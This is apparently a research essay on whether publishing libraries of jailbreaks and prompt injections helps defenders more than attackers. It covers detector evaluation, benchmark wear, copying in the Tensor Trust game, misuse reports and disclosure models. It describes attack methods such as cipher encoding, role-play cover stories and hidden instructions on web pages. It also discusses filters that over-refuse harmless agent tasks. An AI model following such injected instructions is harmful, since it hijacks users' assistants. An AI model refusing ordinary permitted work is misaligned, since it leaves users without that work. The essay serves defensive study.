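The researchers used six kinds of jailbreak, such as writing the request in a cipher or gradually leading a conversation toward a forbidden topic. For each kind, they generated examples for the defense to learn from, a test set in the same form, and a test set in an altered form that the defense had not seen. Each set used different harmful requests. For instance, the defense might learn from requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and the altered test would use Morse code.

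Peng and colleagues then had a language model imitate each observed jailbreak for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each kind of jailbreak, a step they call proliferation. They used the imitations, together with harmless prompts, to adapt five defenses. The best was a guard model that they trained further on the new examples. A guard model reads each prompt before the main model does.

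After one example of each kind, attacks in the same form succeeded 99.6% less often than before, and attacks in the altered form succeeded 93.6% less often, averaged over three main models. Filters that searched for fixed patterns of characters also blocked attacks in the same form well, but their performance dropped more on the altered form. Most of the guard's success came from the imitations. When it trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks across both test sets got through, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on all the imitations.

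If defenders can produce the variations themselves, a small library with one clear example of each kind of attack could be more useful to them than thousands of near-copies.

But every attack in the test belonged to a kind that the guard had already seen, so the results don't show how it would handle a new kind. The researchers, rather than an opponent, also chose the altered forms. The guard refused few harmless prompts, but these came from the same collection of chats as its harmless training examples, which makes it look more accurate than it is. The approach also depends on somebody noticing a successful jailbreak soon afterwards. Peng and colleagues think it suits cases where each failure does little harm. It wouldn't suit an assistant that can send out a confidential contract, because the first successful jailbreak could do serious harm.

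### Filters on data from another source

Later researchers tested filters on data from other sources. In the usual test, a developer pools many datasets, trains on most of the pool and tests on the rest, so both parts contain examples from the same sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, left out one whole dataset at a time instead. If the datasets are D₁ to D_K, the score for dataset i is

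LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and LODO stands for "leave one dataset out".

Fomin tested classifiers that detect attacks by reading a language model's internal activity, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Fomin measured AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. With one Llama model, AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 when the dataset was new to the classifier. Across four models, AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165. Results were worse on some individual datasets. On a dataset of attempts to extract a password, accuracy was 99.5% in the usual test and 79.4% when the classifier had never seen that dataset, though the two figures come from different samples of it.

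One likely reason is that the classifiers learn to recognize datasets. If one collection contains only attacks and another only office email, a classifier can label a prompt correctly by recognizing which collection it came from. When Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, it was right 96.6% of the time. But removing the features most closely tied to particular datasets hardly changed the overall score, so Fomin does not conclude that those features are the cause. *False Sense of Security* (2025) had already attributed near-perfect scores for detectors of this type to testing on familiar data.

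Fomin trained new classifiers for the experiment. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, instead tested fifteen detectors that anyone can download or apply for, each set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Another detector caught 72.2% in AgentDojo and 15.2% in a simulated customer-service setting.

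PIGuard's training data explain the pattern in its results. They include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, with the email or table around the attack. They also include 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in the customer-service data, but only as short prompts. In tool output, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. Nine attacks make a small comparison group, but there is no sign that training on the attack text helped. The training data for the best detector on both agent tests contained other injections planted in documents and tool output, but no attack text from either test.

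A library meant to help people build filters should keep the page, email or tool output in which the attack arrived, because a bare list of attack sentences omits much of what a filter has to learn. The hospital should test a filter on data from its own assistant before trusting a published score.

Filters can do better than this on data they weren't trained on. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports strong results on two benchmarks that were not used in training. Its detector checks whether an instruction fits the user's task, which may make it less dependent on the style of a particular dataset. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), adding 24 training examples raised a classifier's accuracy from 80.6% to 97.6% on a test whose attacks used templates absent from those examples.

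The 24 examples, which were attacks in encoded or split-up form, also taught the classifier to treat the form itself as a sign of attack, because the training data contained no harmless text in those forms. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) raises a related concern that models trained to ignore injections may cut short harmless work on topics missing from their training data. False alarms matter more for agents than for chatbots because one can stop a whole task. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged a harmless notice that a password had changed, and Liu calculated that it would block 59.8% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. Library entries that pair each attack with a harmless text in the same form would reduce false alarms.

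More attack text doesn't always make a better defense. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which agents became easier to hijack after training on more recorded injections, and warns that a large collection may be one attack repeated many times. *GuardNet* (2026) seems to report the opposite. When the developers of a detector removed datasets whose licenses were too restrictive, its F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) fell by about 0.16. The test had only 50 items, so the figure is very rough. The developers thought the removed datasets had contained kinds of attack that the others lacked. If so, both results fit Zhou and colleagues' finding about redundant attacks, that variety matters more than number.

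### How a published test wears out

Once a test is public, developers can train on it. A model taught to refuse 100 published prompts will get a perfect score on them, while the next prompt an attacker writes may work as well as before. Developers can also train on a test by accident, when it ends up in the text they collect from the web.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined how well 26 popular benchmarks guard against this and other problems. They listed 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and gave each a severity between 0 and 1. Its likelihood starts at 1. A precaution lowers the severity, the likelihood or both, and the benchmark earns points equal to the fall in

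risk = severity × likelihood

For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, they can adjust a model until it passes. This problem has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, restricts these repeated runs, which lowers the likelihood of the problem by 0.7. The risk therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points.

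One of the five scores, from 0 to 100, measures longevity. AILuminate received 75 and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, received 52. None of the other 24 benchmarks scored above 28, and six scored zero. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the goals of academic researchers, who publish their data so that others can repeat the work.

These scores are experts' estimates of risk, so they don't measure how many months a test will last. At least one of the scorers had also worked on AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues also looked at how quickly models reached human performance on seven of the benchmarks. Scores rose more slowly on the private ARC-AGI set than on the others, but they acknowledge that seven cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

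There are signs that robustness tests are becoming less useful. In July 2026, *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests, scoring so high that the tests could no longer tell good models apart. The scores could reflect real progress, training on similar attacks, or both, and they aren't enough to show which. OpenAI responded by training a model to find new attacks. A company that can do this needs published attack text less than an organization that can't, such as a hospital.

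Recorded attacks also become less effective when developers replace their models. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that difference arose because contestants had written some of the attacks against the older model. Still, upgrading alone would have protected a user from many of these attacks.

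A high score can also mean that a model has learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent eight models whose weights are public the same harmful requests twice, once plainly and once in the form of a known jailbreak. They measured

RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

where NVR is the share of responses that do not violate the safety standard, and RG, the "resilience gap", is the safety lost under attack. On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. For three of the larger models, however, the gap was negative, so the attacks had made them safer. They may have been responding to the look of the jailbreak, although they may also have failed to understand the disguised request, or the automated judges may have erred. One way to check would be to put harmless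 requests in the same disguise and count the refusals.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections failed when attackers adapted to those defenses, even though they had passed tests against a fixed set of attacks.

### Which attacks become public

The attacks in public collections are not a random sample of the attacks in use. Most of the text in PICorpus came from competitions, whose rules shape what people submit. The spring 2025 contest paid partly for the number of successes, which encourages contestants to reuse whatever works. In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person, that covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. A filter trained on such data would learn many patterns specific to that person.

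Organizers also choose what to release. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen3 and failed against every closed model. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States. This was cautious, but it makes the public set a poor test for anyone who uses a closed model. The hospital could run all 95 against one of those models and see every attack fail, but that would only repeat the organizers' result.

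Criminals have no reason to submit their best methods to a library. Their attacks may be cruder than a contestant's, since they can't read the agent's conversation in advance, or they may rely on delivery tricks that a competition with a fixed injection point never tests. Incident records fill part of this gap, but they cover only attacks that somebody noticed. In the late 2025 competition, thousands of injections succeeded without leaving any sign in the agent's final answer, so a victim who read only that answer would have had nothing to report.

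A hospital that ranks its risks by counting entries in a corpus would therefore mostly be measuring which attacks contestants find profitable. The "realized" grade in ATLAS is a better guide because it requires that a real attacker has used the attack, though attacks without the grade may also have been used without anyone noticing.

### Uses that survive publication

None of this matters much for a regression test, which checks whether a particular fault has returned. If the hospital's supplier has trained its model on the recorded attack and the attack now fails, the test result is still correct, even if the model is no more robust in other respects. The test is most useful when the hospital changes models, because a switch from a strong model to a cheaper one could bring back weaknesses that the staff had stopped thinking about. Attacks found on weak models work quite often on other weak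 models.

Because models don't always respond the same way, one run isn't enough to show that a model resists an attack. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing on a single run and about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. If it works one time in ten, defenders need 29 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. An entry should therefore record how often the attack worked.

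Names and descriptions of attacks also keep their value. Whatever models have learned since, two security teams that use the same term for the same method can compare incidents, divide up testing and spot parts of the list that neither has covered. These benefits don't depend on publishing attack text. MLCommons, for example, sorts jailbreaks by how they work and reports results under those headings, but keeps the prompts secret.

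Repairs last if they limit what an attacker can achieve. For example, requiring users to approve any email to a new address protects against injections nobody has written yet, if users read what they approve. Dziemian and colleagues recommend this kind of defense, such as keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do, because some of the attacks they collected worked across many models. Defenders need only a technique entry to make such a repair, and the entry stays useful when attackers change their wording.

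Filters trained on published text remain somewhat useful against copied attacks and close variants. They have to be retrained as attacks change, and a good score on the same public text doesn't show that the hospital can drop its other defenses. Reproducing a published attack is also still worthwhile, because if it works, the hospital has found a real weakness, however old the entry is. But the attack may fail only because the developer trained against that text, leaving the underlying weakness in place.

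Measuring a system's robustness requires attacks that its developer has not seen. One option is to keep a held-out set of test attacks secret, as the organizers of the spring 2025 competition did with their selected attacks. Another is to keep collecting new ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that took part, lists further rounds of the indirect-injection competition in 2026, the latest in August. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported in October that a new version would offer $300,000 in prizes. An open library can publish these attacks after each round, when they are no longer needed as a secret test but still work as regression tests.

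## What attackers gain when attacks are published

The entry that lets the hospital test its assistant also shows an attacker how to hijack one. The second premise, that publication helps defenders more, therefore depends on how much attackers gain. Counting the attackers who use a published attack overstates this gain, because many of them would otherwise have used a different one.

Attacker uplift is the part of their success that they owe to publication:

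U = S₁ − S₀

S₁ is the expected number of successful attacks if the entry is public, and S₀ is the expected number if it isn't, with the same defenses in both cases. Suppose criminals try the text from the supplier's page on 100 assistants and hijack 20. If they would have hijacked 15 anyway, with attacks they wrote themselves or found on a forum, the uplift is 5. Nobody can observe both numbers, so researchers must estimate S₀ from attackers who did not see the entry.

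An attacker who reads that purchasing assistants obey hidden text on suppliers' pages learns that this kind of attack works. If the entry includes the text, the attacker also saves the time it takes to find wording that works. Contestants in the late 2025 injection competition made about 31 attempts for each success. People who could not have written the text can use it too, because copying it takes no understanding of why it works. With automation, one person can then send it to thousands of assistants and vary the wording whenever one refuses.

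A runnable test gives attackers all of these gains, while a technique entry leaves them to find the wording themselves. Developers and governments have no agreed way to grade the severity of the resulting jailbreaks. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale, partly so that both groups could discuss jailbreaks in the same terms.

### The record is the attack

Attackers have usually had to do some work to use a published flaw in ordinary software. Someone who reads that a program mishandles a certain kind of file must still write and debug code to exploit it. A prompt attack, by contrast, consists of text. As Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *What Victims Take Away*, anyone who can read the log of such an attack can copy it just as easily.

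Even an elaborate jailbreak can be reduced to a template. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 such jailbreaks, 19 of which hide the request in a cipher. Anyone who has the template, and the cipher if there is one, can use the jailbreak without help from an AI model.

Having the text of an attack isn't always enough to carry it out, though. A criminal who copies the wording from the supplier's page still needs a page, email or file that the victim's assistant will read. Attacks with several steps, such as those on payment agents in *APort Vault*, are also hard to copy.

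### What players did with attacks they received

Chen and colleagues studied what people do with a copy of an attack used on them. Their data come from the online game Tensor Trust. Each player guards a virtual bank account with a secret access code and two instructions to a language model, one placed before whatever a visitor types and one after it. An attacker picks another player's account and submits a text, which the game inserts between the two instructions. If the model's entire reply is "access granted", the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the balance.

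Players can open a history of the attacks on their own account, which shows each attack's full text, the model's reply, the result and the money lost. This is the only place in the game where they can read other people's attacks. The designers meant the history to help players repair their defenses, and expected that some would also reuse the attacks they read.

The 563,349 records run from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 are attacks on other players, and the rest are players' own tests. Of the attacks on other players, 7.9% succeeded.

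Active players both send and receive more attacks, so a simple comparison of players who had and hadn't received an attack would be misleading. Chen and colleagues compared texts instead. Each time a player first received an attack text, they drew up to five others that had been in circulation over the previous 24 hours among accounts with the same model and a similar balance. They excluded any text that reached the player within the next 14 days. Then they checked which of the texts the player used against someone else within a week. For each occasion e and text j, they estimated

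Yₑⱼ = β·Receivedₑⱼ + γ·log(1 + Popularityⱼ) + αₑ + δⱼ + εₑⱼ

Y is 1 if the player used the text and 0 otherwise. α accounts for everything about the player at that moment, such as how active they were, and δ accounts for everything about the text, such as how well it was written. ε is the unexplained remainder. β is then the difference in the chance of using the text associated with having received it.

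| What happened when the text arrived | Player used it on someone else within a week |
|---|---|
| It broke the player's defense | 10.0% |
| It made the model reveal the access code | 7.4% |
| The reply began with "access granted" but went on | 1.0% |
| It failed | 0.72% |
| It never reached the player (matched texts) | 0.03% |

Players were 8.8 to 10.0 percentage points more likely, depending on the adjustments used, to use a text that had beaten them than a matched text they had not received. Of the reuse of successful attacks within two weeks, 81% came on the first day.

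Some attacks drew replies that began with "access granted" and then continued. These attacks failed under the rules, but most of the replies looked like successes to a research assistant who did not know the purpose of the study. Players hardly ever reused the text of these attacks, so they seem to have copied attacks that succeeded under the rules rather than ones that only looked successful. However, they used related wordings 2.2 points more often than after an ordinary failure, close to the 2.6-point increase after a success. An attack may therefore pass on an idea even when nobody copies its text, so a technique entry probably gives attackers some help too.

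The players also repaired their defenses. The study counts 12,531 breaches, where a breach is the first time a family of near-identical texts hijacked a particular account. In 27% of breaches, the account's owner returned to the game within a week. In 78% of those cases the owner changed their defense, and in 45% the owner used the attack, or a close variant, on another player. Across all breaches, the figures were 21% and 12%.

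To see whether the repairs worked, Chen and colleagues compared the success of the same family of attacks before and after the change, both against the player who had made it and against other defenders:

D = (after − before, for the target) − (after − before, for the others)

D was −24.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −36.2 to −13.3. This estimate comes from only 203 breaches, and five attack families account for 45% of the weight. The effect was larger when later attacks were more similar to the one that had caused the breach. D was −47.4 points for the exact same text and −16.5 points under a looser definition of a family. Many players apparently blocked the exact wording more effectively than they fixed the underlying weakness.

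A player's repair protected only one account, but an attack that a player copied put other accounts at risk. In about two-thirds of the cases where players reused an attack, they aimed it only at third parties and not at whoever had sent it.

### How much of the attackers' success came from copying

Chen and colleagues also traced the texts behind 300,092 attacks, leaving out very short ones and those that simply entered a stolen code.

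| Origin of the text | Share of attacks | Share of successful hijacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| The attacker had received a related text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| The attacker was the first to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Others had used it earlier, source unknown | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Original texts succeeded about once in 24 attempts, and received texts about once in six. But the 23.2% figure overstates the uplift, because players without a received text would have tried something else. The 26,679 attacks with received texts produced about 4,370 hijacks. At the success rate of original texts, they would have produced about 1,090, which gives a rough uplift of nearly 3,300 hijacks, or 17% of the total. If the players could instead have found texts as good as those of unknown source, the uplift would be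 just under 500, or about 2.5%.

Neither figure is a proper estimate, since the players who reused attacks may have been better than average at writing their own. Still, the gap between them suggests that how much a new library helps attackers depends heavily on what they can already read elsewhere. The first large collection of working text could help them a good deal, but another with the same contents would add very little.

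Most of the copying came from players who were already attacking. Players who had made no attacks in the previous week were only 0.4 points more likely to reuse a text that had beaten them than one that had failed. Among those who had made 50 or more, the difference was 17.4 points. Being beaten changed which text players used but did not make them more likely to attack. Only six of the 3,244 attackers began with a text they had received, but only 77 had received any attack before they first made one, so the game offers little evidence on whether a library would attract new attackers.

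These results are associations, since nobody assigned attacks to players at random. Chen and colleagues tested whether players were instead learning from their attackers in conversation outside the game. If so, players would probably have picked up the same attackers' other texts too, and they didn't. That weakens this explanation, but an attacker might still have shared one particular text, or players might have come across it elsewhere. The records also don't show whether players read the attacks they received.

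Hospital IT staff would also behave differently from these players, because the game permitted attacks and rewarded them with virtual money. The models date from 2023, and most were versions of GPT-3.5. The game also didn't publish attacks. Each player saw only the attacks on their own account, whereas an open library shows every attack to everyone, including people who have nothing to defend. The study provides stronger evidence that people who are already attacking will copy whatever has just worked than it does about how many such people would read a library.

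### Copied jailbreaks in real misuse

Outside games, the main evidence comes from companies that watch for misuse of their own models. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's Threat Intelligence Group described the jailbreak attempts it saw against Gemini as "basic and based on publicly available prompts". Computer Weekly reported that Google found only a "handful" of cases, all low-effort. In one, a hacking group of the kind governments usually back pasted public prompts into Gemini.

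Since then, Google has described attackers who invent a cover story. In November 2025, it reported that some had posed as students to get past Gemini's safeguards. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that told Gemini to act as a security expert and asked for help finding flaws in routers. It's hard to attribute these tactics to publication because, although role-play is one of the best-known kinds of jailbreak, anyone might think of it.

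One case of attackers using published prompt text is clearer. Google's November 2025 report lists FRUITSHELL, a freely available program for controlling someone else's computer, which contains prompts meant to get past AI security tools. Google had seen attackers use it in real operations. They got the prompts as part of a hacking tool and may have paid them no attention, and their use of the program doesn't establish that the prompts fooled any security tool.

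Some criminals can buy access to a jailbroken model instead of finding a jailbreak themselves. The February 2026 edition of Google's tracker covers underground services that resell access to jailbroken commercial models. One seller who copies a prompt from a library could supply hundreds of customers who have never heard of the library, so a few readers could produce a large uplift.

Google wrote in May 2026 that attackers had not achieved a breakthrough against the core protections of the leading models and were instead targeting the software around the models, for example by planting malicious code in widely used libraries and add-ons. Some jailbreaks may still have worked, since the router research suggests that simple cover stories were sometimes useful.

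Reports of this kind can't show how common copying is. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that Anthropic calls notable and novel rather than typical. A criminal who pasted an old jailbreak into Claude and got a refusal would not be notable. A company can also recognize a published prompt more easily than an original one, so it may see most of the failed copying and miss some of the successful attacks. It can't see what people do with models that run on their own computers.

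Conversations from ordinary users offer a little more evidence. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were about as complex as normal chats, even though some of the data came from communities that try to break models for fun. If most people who attempt jailbreaks write simple ones, few can be using the elaborate texts in research collections. But the study identified attempts by how toxic the messages were, so it would count an insulting conversation as a jailbreak attempt and miss a polite request for malware.

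### Injections found on the web

Indirect injections are easier to count because attackers have to leave them where an assistant will read them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) scanned 1.2 billion web addresses, the scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite. With additional results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, they confirmed 15,387 injections and sorted them into 363 templates. Of these, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common template, an instruction for AI readers to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

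The search method partly explains this apparent large-scale copying. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases compiled from published research, industry reports and blogs, and for variations on them, so they would have missed an injection in wholly original wording. Some of the repetition also comes from individual sites using one text on many pages. One template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

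Most of the injections seem to come from website owners who want AI systems to leave them alone. About 78% were in content from the site's own operator. Khodayari and colleagues counted 8,894 that tried to disrupt the AI reader, usually by making it produce nonsense, 4,093 that tried to protect personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 that tried to detect bots, and 1,521 that promoted a product, source or person. An injection could have more than one purpose. Only 13 tried to steal data, nine of them by asking for the system prompt.

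The injections seldom worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injected instructions most often, up to 8% of the time. When the page kept some of its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

In April 2026, Google published its own search of the same web archive. Most of the matches were teaching material, such as research papers and security blogs, so working examples were already easy to find. The real injections were mainly pranks, advice to AI summarizers, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. Google did not see significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale.

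This is the most direct evidence that publishing injections has added little so far. A search for familiar phrases is poor at finding new attacks but should be fairly good at finding copies of known ones. However, the archive contains no private email or company documents and very little social media. A criminal who wanted a particular company's contracts would be more likely to email its assistant than to post on a public page and wait. The searches also end in February 2026, after malicious injections had risen by about a third over three months. Google expects them to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

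### Models that read the library

People who publish attacks have long counted on a delay before inexperienced attackers could use them. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's simulated attacks on clients, writes that such attackers once had to study a published technique, build a lab and work through failures, which gave defenders time to catch up. Fussell argues that AI is removing this delay because models train on public write-ups and can then help anyone carry out the attacks. He expects the best work to move into private groups. His argument is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

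An attack library could reach a model in two ways. A developer might include it in the training data, and the model would then retain some of it even if the library's maintainers later removed an entry. Or an attacker might give the library to an agent as reference material, which requires no training and works as soon as an entry is published.

There is some evidence of attackers giving agents reference material. Google's May 2026 report describes attackers experimenting with a plug-in for Claude's coding agent that draws on more than 85,000 flaws that WooYun, a Chinese bug bounty platform, collected between 2010 and 2016. The flaws are in ordinary software rather than AI systems, but the example shows how a model can make an old archive useful again when it is too large for a person to read through. Google does not attribute a break-in to the plug-in.

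Google also saw one hacking group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check published exploits. Another group used Strix, an agent tool for security testing, against a Japanese technology company. Strix closely resembles the runnable tests in an AI attack library, and its misuse suggests that attackers will use automated testing tools when they are convenient.

By November, Google was reporting in the latest edition of its tracker that attackers were moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several agents work together. Mancini (2026) reported in The Hill that these frameworks can scan software updates, work out which flaw each one repairs, and build an attack on systems that haven't installed it, without human involvement. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that the attacks exploit known problems much faster and on a larger scale but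 use no groundbreaking methods. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google's announcement of the findings, also promotes the company's own automated defense product, so Google has an interest in making the threat sound urgent.

If attack libraries follow the same pattern, automation will matter most for companies that are slow to act on an entry. An agent can try a new injection on many assistants within hours of publication, while the hospital might take weeks to approve a change to its own assistant.

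Defenders can use the same abilities. Peng and colleagues had a model turn one example of a jailbreak into a thousand imitations for training a filter, and OpenAI trains a model to find new attacks before outsiders do. Google tests Gemini automatically for indirect injection. Its Big Sleep agent looks for unknown flaws in software and has helped find one that attackers were about to use. In principle, the hospital could have an agent run every new entry against its assistant overnight. It would have the advantage of knowing its own system prompt, being able to read the logs, and not risking an account ban. But defenders still have to repair the weaknesses they find. Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve indirect prompt injection once and move on.

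None of these cases isolates what a library of AI attacks adds. An experiment could do so by giving the same agent the same targets with and without the library and counting the successful attacks. It would then repeat the comparison with an agent that finds and repairs weaknesses. So far, there is good evidence that AI speeds up both attackers' and defenders' use of public records, but not that it helps one side more.

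### Attackers who could manage without it

Supporters of publication often argue that skilled attackers will work out the methods for themselves, and some evidence supports this. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* came from experienced testers attacking real safeguards, rather than from published research. In Tensor Trust, nearly half of the successful hijacks used a text that the attacker was the first to submit.

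Even people who can write their own attacks copy when copying is easier. The most active players in Tensor Trust reused attacks the most, and a hacking group with the resources to develop better ones still tried public jailbreaks on Gemini. For such attackers, a library mainly saves time, and although the benefit per attack may be small, they make a great many attacks.

The gap between skilled and unskilled attackers is also narrowing. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors stood out by how well they coordinated AI systems to do the work, and no longer by their technical skill. CyberScoop drew a similar conclusion from Anthropic's September 2026 report, whose cases include a group of Chinese undergraduates producing software exploits.

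Capable agents could make a library either more or less dangerous. An unskilled attacker with such an agent can use entries that would once have been too difficult. But if the agent can invent attacks that work just as well, S₀ rises and the library adds less. Which effect is larger probably depends on how well the target is defended. A capable agent may need no help against a poorly defended assistant, but when most attempts fail, a text that has recently succeeded could save it a long search.

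## When publishing an attack does more good than harm

Once the text from the supplier's page is public, some criminals will copy it and some companies will repair their assistants. Publication helps defenders more than attackers only if the repairs prevent more harm than the copying causes. Computer-security researchers have argued about this trade-off for decades, and much of the case for publishing AI attacks comes from their conclusions about ordinary software.

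### Swire's model of disclosure

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) argues that the effect of a disclosure depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Swire uses these two factors to explain when security engineers are right that "there is no security through obscurity" and when the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" is right.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
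|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure hardly matters | Open source: disclose |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: depends on which effect is larger |

A role-play jailbreak that has circulated on forums for years belongs in the public domain category, because publishing it again changes almost nothing. The location of a minefield belongs in the military category. Publishing working text that hijacks a purchasing assistant helps both attackers and defenders a good deal, so it belongs in the information sharing category. For that category, the matrix alone isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

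Swire explains that computing differs from warfare because attackers can try again. Secrecy protects best against a first attack, but hackers can probe a firewall or a mass-market program repeatedly with little effort or risk and learn something each time, so they will probably find the weakness anyway. Public chatbots fit this description well. Contestants in the injection competitions failed far more often than they succeeded and lost nothing by failing. A hospital's private assistant fits less well, since an attacker who emails it an injection may never see the reply, and a strange email could alert the staff. But if the hospital bought the assistant from a vendor, the attacker may be able to rent the same product and practice on it.

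According to Swire, people who favor openness make three assumptions. The first is that disclosure gives attackers little or no help. This seems wrong for working attack text, since Tensor Trust players readily reused texts that had just beaten them, but it is more plausible for technique entries. The second is that disclosure improves the design of defenses. Anyone who reads open-source code can propose a better version, but an outsider who reads about an attack on a commercial model can change only the filters and permissions around the model. The third is that disclosure spreads good defenses to third parties, which requires them to read the entry and act on it.

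Swire concludes that secrecy suits armies because an army can identify its own people and order them to strengthen their defenses. Disclosure does more good when there are many unknown users, no channel reaches only the friendly ones, and nobody can order a repair. By this test, a developer that hosts a model on its own servers is close to the military case, because it has a list of its customers and can change the model for all of them. A model with downloadable weights is closer to open-source software, because nobody knows everyone who has downloaded it.

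An early review, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), praised Swire's paper but called its model only semi-mathematical because it ranks the variables as high or low without assigning them numbers.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on AI research

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Researchers who favored openness also drew on computer security. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news, published its code and later the full model, arguing that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed one to study. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether conclusions about disclosing software flaws apply to AI research.

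How much attackers gain from a publication depends partly on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway. Researchers often also argue that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument because everyone in a field can use it at once. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This advice also applies to attack libraries, because the maintainers of each could justify publishing an attack by pointing to the others, and together they would publish everything.

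Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code extends this zone to people with very little skill, and working attack text presumably extends it to anyone who can copy and paste it.

Whether publishing an attack helps defenders depends partly on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Software does well on all three. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in locks. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks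 in each building by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively suggest that AI research is more like locks than software. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to do more harm than good in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

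However, they were mostly writing about AI used as a weapon against people, whereas an attack library records attacks on AI systems, whose owners can change them. Their list of factors is therefore more useful here than their conclusion, and the factors can be turned fairly directly into a calculation.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that many companies use similar assistants, and that each has some chance per year of a breach through one particular attack. Let p₀ be that chance if nobody publishes the attack. After publication, let p₁ be the chance for a company that repairs its assistant and p₂ the chance for one that doesn't, and let f be the share of companies that repair. The average risk after publication is

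f·p₁ + (1 − f)·p₂

Publishing helps if this is less than p₀, which is the case when

f > (p₂ − p₀) / (p₂ − p₁)

The numerator is the extra risk that publication creates for a company that does nothing, and the denominator is how much a repair reduces risk.

With the invented figures p₀ = 4%, p₁ = 1% and p₂ = 7%, the threshold is 3/6, or 50%. If 70% of companies repair, the average risk falls from 4% to 2.8%. If only 30% do, it rises to 5.2%. If the entry describes the technique but leaves out the text, fewer attackers will manage to use it, so the risk to a company that does nothing might be 5% instead of 7%. The threshold then drops to 1/4, or 25%.

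Publishing an attack can lower the average risk while raising it for some companies. Even if 70% of companies make the repair, the risk to a hospital that never does rises from 4% to 7%.

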